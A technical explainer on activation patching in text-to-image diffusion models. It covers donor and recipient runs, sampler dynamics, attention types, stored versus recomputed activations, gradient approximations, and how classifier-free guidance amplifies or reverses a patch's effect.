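# Activation Patching in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

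## Activation patching and how a diffusion model makes an image

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular feature of its output. A network processes an input through a series of layers, and the arrays of numbers that the layers compute are its activations. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input and replaces the activation at the same point with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves closer to what the first input produced, the saved activation carried information that the output depends on.

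Researchers first developed activation patching on language models. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image from a written prompt. Such a model runs the same network many times to make one image, starts from random noise, and outputs an image rather than a word. Each of these differences from a language model complicates the experiment.

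The run that supplies the activation is the donor run, and the run that receives it is the recipient run. (Much of the literature has "source" and "destination", or "source" and "base".)

### Three runs on one sentence

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wanted to know where in this stack a model retrieves a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model three times.

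1. In the clean run the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right continuation is "Seattle". The experimenters save the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run they feed in the same sentence but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model has now lost much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, and "Seattle" becomes improbable.
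3. In the patched run they repeat the corrupted run, except that at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run.

The score is the probability of "Seattle" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. For a nearly identical prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. They also rescale the score so that facts with different starting probabilities become comparable:

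$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of zero means the patch had no effect, and a score of one means it restored the full clean probability. A patch that raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462 would score one half.

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, which is a lot for one vector out of several hundred. But a vector at layer 15 of the clean run already contains the results of the fourteen layers below, so the patch shows that the information passes through that point, not where the model computed it. A high patching score also doesn't indicate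 which weights to edit. Hase and colleagues rewrote 652 facts in another model, GPT-J, and found that the patching score explained just 0.1% more of the variation in how well the edits worked than the choice of layer alone did.

Probability is only one possible measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. With either measure, one pass through the network yields one number, and the experimenter can repeat the patch for hundreds of layers and positions with little computation.

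### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning behind the score comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug and give each patient exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug. This is rarely feasible with people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

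A neural network can be run under both conditions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave the aspirin's role to individual neurons and attention heads (units that move information from one word to another). Given "The nurse said that", their model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the text, set a single neuron to the value it had taken under "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. This change is the indirect effect of the wording through that neuron.

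### Restoration and injection

Meng and colleagues used restoration, copying intact activations into a damaged run to see whether the lost answer would return. Vig and colleagues used injection, putting an activation from a different prompt into an undamaged run to see whether the answer would change. *PatchLens* (2026) has an example of injection in which the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The test is whether the patched run shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris".

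The two designs support different conclusions. If a restoration succeeds, the patched activations were sufficient to bring the behaviour back. If an activation from an altered prompt breaks the behaviour of an intact run, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an output requires the right signal from both components A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupt, while overwriting either one in an intact run destroys the output. If A and B are redundant, restoring either is enough, and overwriting only one has no visible effect because the other still produces the output. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss half of the mechanism. With an injection, it also helps to check separately whether the old answer disappeared and whether the new one appeared, since a patch that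 merely disrupts the computation removes the old answer without producing the new one.

"Denoising" has two meanings in this area. In the language-model literature, it often means patching activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, and "noising" means the reverse. In a diffusion model, denoising is the process that makes the image.

### From a prompt to a picture

A text encoder, which is a separate network, first turns a prompt such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall" into one vector per token, called the token embeddings. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Basu and colleagues describe this encoder as twelve blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Information in the encoder flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "bicycle" can already contain information about "red".

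The picture starts as random noise. The user or the program picks a seed, an integer that determines the random-number generator's output and therefore every value of the initial noise. The noise has the dimensions of a compressed version of the picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image and another reconstructs it, and ran the diffusion process on the compressed version. This compressed image, which is partly noisy during generation, is called the latent. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), an image of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour channels becomes a latent of 32 by 32 positions with four channels, which contains one forty-eighth as many numbers.

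The network that works on the latent is the denoiser. In training, developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much image and how much noise are mixed. It is close to 1 when $t$ is small and the image is nearly clean, and close to 0 when $t$ is large and almost only noise remains. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, $t$ and the caption's token embeddings, and is trained to predict the noise that was added.

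Generation runs the other way, from $t = T$ down to 0. At each step a sampler, a fixed formula outside the network, uses the predicted noise to compute a slightly cleaner latent. The sampler from *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), known as DDIM, first solves the equation above for $z_0$, which gives a guess at the finished latent, and then mixes that guess with the predicted noise at the next, lower noise level. The general version also adds fresh random noise at each step. With that term set to zero the sampler is deterministic, and the whole update reduces to

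$$z_{t-1} = a_t\, z_t + b_t\, e(z_t, c, t)$$

where $z_t$ is the current latent, $z_{t-1}$ the next one, $c$ the token embeddings, $t$ the step, and $e(z_t, c, t)$ the noise that the denoiser predicts. (In practice $e$ combines two evaluations of the denoiser, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt.) The coefficients depend on the noise schedule alone:

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}$$

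If $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step, then $a_t$ is about 1.095 and $b_t$ is about −0.142, so the sampler slightly enlarges the current latent and subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise. Flow-based models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX predict a velocity, which is a direction between noise and image. With the simplest sampler, their update has the same form, with $a_t = 1$ and $b_t$ equal to the signed size of the step.

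In this equation, overwriting an activation inside the denoiser changes $e$. This change, multiplied by $b_t$, carries into the next latent, which the denoiser takes as input at the next step. The sequence of latents from $z_T$ to $z_0$ is the trajectory. Its early steps, which have large $t$, work on something close to pure noise, and its late steps work on a nearly finished picture. Rombach and colleagues give a range of 25 to 1,000 steps for the models of their time, whereas *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses four for the distilled model FLUX.1 [schnell]. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns $z_0$ into pixels in a single pass. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a deterministic sampler produces the same red bicycle again.

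### Inside the denoiser

Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network whose "down" blocks shrink the latent's grid, whose "mid" block works at the lowest resolution, and whose "up" blocks restore the original size. The blocks contain three kinds of layer in varying numbers, and Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in total. Residual convolutional layers combine each position with its neighbours and add the result to their input. Self-attention lets every image position draw on every other. Cross-attention brings in the prompt. Skip connections also pass activations directly from the down blocks to the up blocks at the same resolution, so a patch in the mid block does not change those activations.

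All attention layers follow one formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In cross-attention, the model multiplies each image position's features by a learned matrix to get a query, which is a row of $Q$. It multiplies each text token's embedding by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of each query and key, keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention map. For example, a position on the frame of the bicycle might put 0.6 of its weight on "bicycle" and 0.2 on "red", and it then receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those proportions. A token's value is therefore the information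 it contributes, and the map determines how much of it each position receives. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the image.

Transformers have largely replaced the U-Net in newer systems. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes this shift in advanced diffusion models, and *Generative Models* (2026) counts transformers as a dominant family. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small square patches (unrelated to activation patching), turns each into a token, and sends the tokens through a stack of similar blocks at constant resolution. Each block rescales and shifts its activations according to the step $t$. Some of these models, including PixArt-α, keep cross-attention for the text.

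Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention. The model computes queries, keys and values for image tokens and text tokens using separate weights, then concatenates them and performs a single attention operation. At 512 by 512 pixels, FLUX.1 has 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens, and each of these 1,536 tokens can attend to all the others. One part of the attention map corresponds to cross-attention, with image tokens attending to text tokens. In another part, text tokens attend to image tokens, which carries information from the image into the text. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks of this kind, followed by 38 in which image and text tokens share the same weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks and keeps the weights separate throughout.

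The type of attention determines whether an experimenter needs a donor run of the denoiser. In a U-Net with ordinary cross-attention, every cross-attention layer receives the same fixed token embeddings from the text encoder. To find out what layer 12 does with the word "red", an experimenter can give that layer the embeddings of "a blue bicycle against a brick wall" and leave the others alone, without a donor run. Under joint attention, each block passes an altered version of the text to the next, as Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*. By block 12 the text vectors contain information from the image, so they depend on the seed and the step as well as the prompt, and the experimenter can get the vectors for "blue" only by running the model on the blue prompt and saving them. Staniszewski and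 colleagues use "injection" only for supplying the fixed embeddings and "patching" for saving keys and values from a donor run. Both are injections in the wider sense, since both bring material from another prompt into an intact run.

### Choices that a language-model experiment does not face

Basu and colleagues used almost the same three runs as Meng and colleagues. They added noise to the embedding of a word such as "Van Gogh", copied one layer's activation at a time from the clean run into the corrupted one, and compared the resulting pictures. They copied the activation at every denoising step, but one could also patch only the early steps or only the late ones. The copied activation poses a problem because the two runs have different latents by the tenth step, so it reflects the clean run's half-formed picture as well as its prompt.

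The experimenter also has to choose the seeds. If the donor and recipient runs start from different noise, the bicycle may be on the left in one image and on the right in the other, and a change in the output may have nothing to do with the word under study. A patch that works with one seed may also fail with another. Each step evaluates the denoiser once with the prompt and once without it, so the experimenter can patch either branch or both.

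A text-to-image diffusion model has more kinds of component to patch than a language model, where the same two kinds of sublayer repeat in every layer. A U-Net has convolutions, self-attention and cross-attention at several resolutions, and the text encoder is a separate network that runs before it. Choosing a position also works differently. The position of the token "Needle" in a sentence is known before the model runs, but the bicycle has no position in the latent until it forms during the denoising trajectory. Restricting a patch to a region of the image therefore requires some way of finding that region first.

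Finally, the experimenter needs a way to measure the patch's effect. A language model outputs a probability for "Seattle", but a denoiser doesn't output one for "red bicycle", so the experimenter has to judge the finished picture another way. Basu and colleagues used CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image fits a caption. Staniszewski and colleagues tested lettering on signs by running a text-recognition program to check whether the new word had appeared. They separately compared the rest of the picture with the original, because a patch can put the right word on the sign but spoil everything around it.

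## Patching a network that runs many times per image

A sampler with 50 steps and two branches calls the denoiser 100 times to make one image, and every call computes every activation afresh. A saved activation therefore needs a longer address than it does in a language model. The address consists of the component, the step, the branch (with the prompt or without it) and the position, which is a cell of the latent's grid for image activations and a token for text activations. The following loop records activations and patches them:

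```
SAMPLE(prompt, seed, donor_cache, selection):
    z = noise(seed)
    for t = T, T-1, ..., 1:
        for branch in (conditional, unconditional):
            text = encode(prompt) if branch is conditional, else encode("")
            run the denoiser on (z, text, t); at each component k:
                h = the activation that k computes
                own_cache[k, t, branch, :] = h
                for each position p with (k, t, branch, p) in selection:
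                    h[p] = donor_cache[k, t, branch, p]
                continue with h
            e[branch] = the denoiser's output
        z = a[t] * z + b[t] * combine(e[conditional], e[unconditional])
    return decode(z), own_cache
```

The function `combine` merges the two branches into one noise prediction. The experimenter first calls `SAMPLE` on the donor prompt with an empty selection and keeps the cache, then calls it on the recipient prompt with that cache and a selection of addresses to overwrite. When Basu and colleagues restored a layer, they selected one component at every step, in both branches and at every position.

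Suppose the donor prompt is "a blue bicycle against a brick wall", the recipient prompt has "red" in place of "blue", and both runs start from the same noise $z_T$. After one step there are three different latents:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{donor:}\quad & z^{D}_{T-1} = a_T z_T + b_T\, e(z_T, c_D, T)\\
\text{recipient, unpatched:}\quad & z_{T-1} = a_T z_T + b_T\, e(z_T, c_R, T)\\
\text{recipient, patched:}\quad & \tilde z_{T-1} = a_T z_T + b_T\, \tilde e(z_T, c_R, T)
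\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c_D$ and $c_R$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and $\tilde e$ is the recipient's noise prediction with the patch in place. The patched latent normally differs from both the unpatched latent and the donor's, because it would match the first only if the patch changed nothing and the second only if the patch turned the recipient's whole prediction into the donor's. At the second step, the cache therefore supplies an activation that the donor computed on $z^{D}_{T-1}$, while the patched network is working on $\tilde z_{T-1}$. The difference between these latents tends to grow as the images form. A patch that begins halfway through sampling has this mismatch from its first step, because the two prompts have already made the latents differ.

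### Stored and recomputed donors

The procedure above uses stored donor activations, as Staniszewski and colleagues did for the text keys and values of Stable Diffusion 3. *ActErase* (2026), a method for removing concepts from generated images, also collects activations beforehand and puts them into a new diffusion run.

With a recomputed donor, the experimenter saves nothing in advance. At each step they run the denoiser with the donor prompt on the recipient's current latent, keep the activation they need, discard the noise prediction, and then run the recipient with the patch. If $h_k$ is the activation of component $k$, the two designs insert

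$$h_k(z^{D}_t, c_D, t)\ \text{ (stored)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_k(\tilde z_t, c_D, t)\ \text{ (recomputed)}.$$

A recomputed activation differs from the one it replaces only because of the prompt, whereas a stored activation also brings in part of the donor's picture. In their replacement rule, Basu and colleagues specify the layer but not the latent from which to compute the activation, so anyone repeating their experiment has to choose between the two designs.

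Stored and recomputed activations are both legitimate counterfactuals, but they treat different things as the network. Using stored activations treats the whole chain of 50 steps as the network, so a layer at step 20 is one node, and the patch inserts the value that node took in the donor run. Using recomputed activations treats a single call of the denoiser as the network, so the patch inserts the value the layer takes when only the prompt changes and the latent stays the same. In restoration experiments, once the corrupted run has settled on the wrong object, clean-prompt activations recomputed on its latent partly represent that object too, so a failed restoration at a late step is weak evidence that the layer is unimportant.

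The choice between stored and recomputed activations makes no difference for the keys and values in a U-Net's ordinary cross-attention layers. These are the token embeddings multiplied by fixed weights, $K = cW^K$ and $V = cW^V$, so they don't depend on the latent or the step. Stored and recomputed copies are therefore identical at every step and for every seed. DeepFloyd IF also puts image features into the keys and values of these layers, but the same holds there if the patch covers only the text part, which is the part that Staniszewski and colleagues overwrote.

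Under joint attention the two copies differ from the second block onwards, because by then the text tokens have already read from the image.

| Activation | Depends on | Stored and recomputed copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values in a U-Net | prompt | always |
| Text keys and values, first joint-attention block | prompt, step | at the same step |
| Text keys and values, later joint-attention blocks | prompt, step, latent | only while the latents are equal |
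| Queries, attention maps, outputs of attention and convolution layers | step, latent, usually prompt | only while the latents are equal |

### Single-step and trajectory effects

A patch has an immediate effect on one noise prediction and an eventual effect on the picture. Write $z_t$ for the latents of the unpatched recipient run and $\tilde z_t$ for those of the patched run. The single-step effect holds the latent fixed:

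$$s_t = \tilde e(z_t, c, t) - e(z_t, c, t)$$

The trajectory effect is the difference between the final latents, $\tilde z_0 - z_0$, or in practice the difference in a score between the two decoded images.

Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, derived the link between the two for another kind of disturbance. They studied compressed diffusion models, whose noise predictions are slightly wrong at every step, and a patch enters the equations in the same way as such an error. Let $\delta_t = \tilde z_t - z_t$. Subtracting the unpatched update from the patched one, and approximating the denoiser by a straight line around $z_t$, gives

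$$\delta_{t-1} \approx (a_t + b_t J_t)\,\delta_t + b_t\, s_t$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the patched noise prediction with respect to the latent. The last term is new disturbance from the patch at this step. The first term is old disturbance, which the sampler rescales by $a_t$ and to which the denoiser responds through $J_t$. Both runs start from the same noise, so $\delta_T = 0$, and repeated substitution gives

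$$\delta_0 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big[(a_1 + b_1J_1)(a_2 + b_2J_2)\cdots(a_{i-1} + b_{i-1}J_{i-1})\Big]\, b_i\, s_i$$

Each single-step effect thus passes through all later updates. (Zhong and colleagues print the formula with a product over steps $i+1$ to $T$, which come before the disturbance, but their own recursion leads to the version here.) *ASSERT* (2026), which concerns diffusion models on analogue chips, draws the same distinction. A change in the predicted noise shifts one update by a fixed coefficient, but its effect on the final output also depends on how the altered latent changes every later call of the network.

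In a one-dimensional example with the earlier values $a = 1.095$ and $b = -0.142$, whether a disturbance grows or shrinks depends on the denoiser's derivative $J$. If $J$ is 0.5, each later step multiplies the disturbance by about 1.024, so it is 1.6 times as large after twenty steps. If $J$ is 1, the factor is about 0.953, and twenty steps shrink the disturbance to 0.38 of its size. In the second case, the denoiser removes part of the disturbance as noise.

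It is unsettled which case applies to real models. Zhong and colleagues measured the largest factor by which $a_t + b_tJ_t$ can stretch any disturbance, averaged over 100 generations from a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The factor exceeded 1 throughout, and they concluded that errors tend to grow exponentially. The measurement does not support a conclusion that strong, because the most-stretched direction can differ from one step to the next and a patch's disturbance need not lie along it. *Stochastic Diversity Windows* (2026) cites work by Li and Zeng on the opposite condition, under which the updates shrink a perturbation. The straight-line approximation also has limits. *CCS* (2025) gives visual examples of a DDIM sampler's output changing roughly linearly with the strength of a perturbation to the initial noise, but replacing a whole layer at 50 steps may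 be a much larger change.

A stored donor activation is constant, so the patched layer's output no longer depends on the latent and $J_t$ loses every path through that layer, whereas a recomputed activation still changes with the latent.

A single-step effect answers whether, given this half-finished picture, the component alters what the denoiser predicts at this noise level. It cannot show whether the finished picture would have been different, because later steps may repair the change or build on it. For that question the experimenter needs the trajectory effect, which in turn cannot separate what the component did from how the rest of the run reacted. An experimenter who wants to look at a single-step effect can convert it into a change in the denoiser's guess at the finished latent, by solving the noise-mixing equation for $z_0$:

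$$\Delta \hat z_0 = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\; s_t$$

At $\alpha_t = 0.5$ the factor is −1, and at $\alpha_t = 0.01$ it is about −10. The experimenter must therefore choose whether to measure raw single-step effects in the predicted noise, the next latent or the guessed picture before comparing them across steps.

### Patches that take the network outside its normal range

A patch combines activations that never occurred together in an ordinary run. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines how often patched activations fall outside the range that a network produces by itself, and when this matters. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. If the experimenter takes the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, the patched point is $(r, r)$, which lies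 $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that repeatedly mixing coordinates in this way eventually produces points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. It also reports tests of three common interventions on language models. In each case, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

Such divergence is harmless to many conclusions if it has no effect on later layers, for instance because the next weight matrix multiplies it by zero. A patch is dangerous when it produces the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses. In the paper's constructed example, three hidden units feed a score, each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a positive score means class A. Class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2 but never unit 3. The patch adds the average difference between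 the classes to a class-B activation, which changes the answer to A for both class-B inputs, but for one of them only unit 3 is active. An experimenter who checked only the answer would mistake this for a success.

An extension of the example adds a context value, and the patch looks safe in one context but fails in another. The network normally chooses a third class, C, only when the context value exceeds 1. With the patch, it switches to C at 0.75.

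Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far a patch diverges and repeating it in different contexts. They also suggest checking which normally silent units the patch activates, and projecting the patched activation back onto the natural range. Their own example gives a reason to be cautious about projection. Projection removes the false flip through unit 3, but the projected point is the average of the two genuine class-A activations, and that average scores zero under the circuit's weights. Projection therefore also removes the flip through unit 1, even though genuine class-A inputs use that unit.

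The paper's remedy adds a training term to methods that learn which directions in an activation to swap. The term penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. On a synthetic task, it reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. In related tests, lower divergence was also associated with better transfer to classes outside the training set. The paper doesn't claim that the term rules out hidden routes.

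Some of this carries over to a denoiser. The context test does so directly, because the experimenter can repeat a patch with other prompts and seeds. Measuring divergence is possible but needs more care about the comparison. When an experimenter copies a whole layer's output, the copied array did occur in a real run, so by itself it isn't abnormal. The abnormality lies in its combination with the recipient's latent and skip connections, and the place to look for it is in the layers after the patch. A recomputed donor removes the mismatch between pictures but leaves the mismatch between prompts. (Setting a layer to zero instead of patching it goes further, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, labels this outside the normal distribution by construction.)

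The reference activations should come from the same step. Mazur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate individual layers of FLUX. When the networks for the text side didn't receive the step as input, they either made twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The reference should also come from ordinary sampling runs rather than from training images with noise added. During sampling, the denoiser already receives latents that differ from those in training, and the errors accumulate (*Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, 2023).

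The remaining proposals fit less well. Stable Diffusion's U-Net uses smooth activation functions, which have no clear "off" state, so a list of newly active units is hard to define. The training term requires an intervention with learnable parameters, and copying a layer has none. Visible damage to the image is a cruder warning sign. *ActErase* reports that patching entire feature maps often degrades image quality by disrupting unrelated content. If a patch removes a bicycle but also smears the wall, the experimenter has little reason to conclude that the layer carried information about bicycles.

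### The identity check

Before interpreting any patch, the experimenter should patch a run with its own activations. With the same seed, prompt and deterministic sampler, the patch replaces each selected activation with the value it already had, so the image must be the same apart from rounding. If the donor is recomputed, the equivalent check uses the recipient's prompt as the donor prompt.

A changed image points to a fault in the code. The cache may be off by one step, the program may have swapped the two branches, or the sampler may be adding fresh noise from an unseeded generator. Mazur and colleagues built the same requirement into their attribution method. They replace parts of FLUX with simpler versions and add stored corrections so that the output on the original input stays the same.

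Code that never applies the patch also passes this check, but a second test catches that fault. The experimenter starts both runs from the same noise and replaces the denoiser's final output in the recipient run with the donor's, in both branches and at every step. The recipient run must then reproduce the donor's image, because the sampler receives the same noise predictions from the same starting point.

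### What a sweep costs

Testing each component separately requires a new image for each. For a U-Net with 70 layers, 100 prompts and one seed,

$$70 \times 100 \times 1 = 7{,}000 \text{ images},$$

and testing ten separate time windows for each layer raises the total to 70,000. At 50 steps and two branches, that is 7 million calls of the denoiser. If an image takes five seconds, the larger sweep runs for about four days on one processor. A second seed doubles all of these figures. Published sweeps are of this order: Staniszewski and colleagues tested 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL on 100 validation prompts from each of two benchmarks, which comes to 14,000 patched images at one seed per prompt.

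Starting each patched run from a saved latent avoids some of this work, because the run is identical to the unpatched one until its window begins. With ten windows of five steps, the run for the first window takes all 50 steps, the second 45 and the last only five. The total is 275 steps instead of 500, which reduces 7 million calls to 3.85 million. Measuring single-step effects for every layer at each of the 50 steps takes only 700,000 calls, as many as the sweep of 7,000 images without windows.

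Computation and memory use also depend on whether the donor activations are recomputed or stored. If the patch covers only the conditional branch, recomputing them adds a third network call to the usual two at each patched step. Storing them adds almost no computation but takes up memory. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, a layer at the highest resolution outputs 64 × 64 positions with 320 channels, or 2.6 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Storing that output for 50 steps and two branches takes 262 megabytes for one layer of one image. The keys and values of a cross-attention layer at that resolution take about 0.1 megabytes, and the same copy can be used at every step.

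### Gradient approximations

In language models, researchers often avoid the full sweep with attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe it as a straight-line estimate of what a real patch would do. If $M$ is the score, $h$ an activation and $\Delta h$ the difference between the donor's and the recipient's value, then

$$M(h + \Delta h) - M(h) \approx \nabla_h M \cdot \Delta h$$

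One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives $\nabla_h M$ for every component at once. Each estimate then requires one dot product instead of a new run.

The estimate fails when the score curves between the two values. Its leading error is $\tfrac12 \Delta h^{\top} H \Delta h$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patch, whose contribution was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component and almost uncorrelated with it. They propose computing the error term and dividing its size by that of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means that even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. Their experiments cover five families of language models and no diffusion models. The problem is likely to be worse in diffusion models because, for a trajectory effect, the layers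 after the patch include every later call of the denoiser. At two calls per step, a patch at the first of 50 steps has 98 further calls after it, and the gradient has to pass back through them all.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components: when the softmax in an attention layer is saturated, so that small changes barely move it, and when positive and negative effects cancel. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that the method also fails with any score whose gradient is zero at the starting point, such as a measure of distance from the unpatched output. For images, this rules out an obvious choice, the squared pixel difference between the patched and unpatched picture. Before any patch, that difference is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every component would receive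 an estimate of zero.

Most gradient methods for diffusion models use a single sampling step. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) estimated the effect of setting individual weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to zero. Their score compares the noise predicted with and without a concept in the prompt, so the gradient never passes through the sampling loop. The estimates correlated well with the actual change in this score across 1,000 random deletions, but they were not checked in the same way against changes in finished images. The images offer some indirect support. When the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores for "chain saw" were deleted, the share of chain-saw images that a classifier recognised fell from 69% to zero, though recognition of nine other classes also fell, from 79% to 69%.

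*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) takes a first-order expansion through the whole generation process, but it estimates the effect of removing an entire diffusion model from an ensemble. Mazur and colleagues trace influences between features inside FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, holding the attention maps fixed. Each of their graphs covers one feature at one step and, when guidance is used, only the conditional branch. None of the three methods estimates how patching a layer changes the finished image.

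An experimenter could still use single-step gradients to shortlist layers and then patch those layers in full, after checking on a small sample that the two methods rank layers similarly. How much computation this saves depends on how much detail the experimenter wants. One of Mazur and colleagues' graphs, for example, takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 data-centre GPU.

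## Classifier-free guidance and the two branches of each step

In most text-to-image models, the function `combine` in the sampling loop is classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the effect of a patch by a factor that depends on which branches are patched. At a common Stable Diffusion setting, guidance can multiply the same change to a noise prediction by 7.5, leave it unchanged, or reverse its sign.

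### What guidance does

An earlier method, classifier guidance, trained a separate image classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to push each step towards the right class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got a similar effect from the denoiser alone. During training they replaced the class label with an empty one at random, so a single network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. In a text-to-image model the caption takes the place of the label. At each sampling step the two predictions are combined as

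$$\hat e = e_u + w\,(e_c - e_u)$$

where $e_c$ is the conditional prediction, made with the prompt, $e_u$ is the unconditional prediction, made with an empty prompt, and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the sampler ignores the prompt, at $w = 1$ it uses the conditional prediction as it stands, and above 1 it extrapolates past it.

The reason for extrapolating comes from Bayes' rule. A noise prediction estimates the direction in which noisy latents become less probable, so the difference between the two predictions estimates how the probability of the prompt changes with the latent:

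$$e_c - e_u \approx -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_z \log p(c \mid z_t)$$

Removing more of this difference moves the latent towards pictures that fit the prompt better. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two learned predictions need not be the gradient of any real classifier, so the derivation motivates the formula but doesn't guarantee its effect. In practice, a higher scale makes images clearer but less varied. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) shows that Stable Diffusion XL produces varied but fuzzy images at low scales, and crisp, similar and oversaturated ones at high scales.

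Papers write the formula in different ways. Basu and colleagues use $e_c + \alpha(e_c - e_u)$, where $\alpha$ without a subscript has nothing to do with the noise schedule $\alpha_t$. Expanding it gives

$$e_c + \alpha(e_c - e_u) = e_u + (1+\alpha)(e_c - e_u)$$

so $w = 1 + \alpha$, and a scale of 7.5 corresponds to $\alpha = 6.5$. Ho and Salimans use the letter $w$ for this $\alpha$, which means that their "$w = 1$" is a scale of 2 here. Software adds another convention: Mazur and colleagues list a guidance scale of 0.0 for FLUX.1 [schnell], meaning that guidance is off, whereas zero in the formula above would discard the prompt.

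### How a patch passes through the formula

Suppose a patch changes the conditional prediction by $d_c$ and the unconditional prediction by $d_u$. The guided prediction becomes

$$(e_u + d_u) + w\,(e_c + d_c - e_u - d_u) = \hat e + w\,d_c - (w-1)\,d_u$$

At $w = 7.5$, a patch that shifts the prediction by $d$ in the branches it touches has these effects:

| Branch patched | Shift of the guided prediction | Shift of the next latent, with $b_t = -0.142$ |
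|---|---|---|
| conditional only | $7.5\,d$ | $-1.065\,d$ |
| both, by the same amount | $7.5\,d - 6.5\,d = d$ | $-0.142\,d$ |
| unconditional only | $-6.5\,d$ | $+0.923\,d$ |

If $d$ makes a bicycle bluer, patching only the unconditional branch makes it less blue. An experimenter who swapped the branches by mistake would conclude that the layer suppresses a colour that it promotes.

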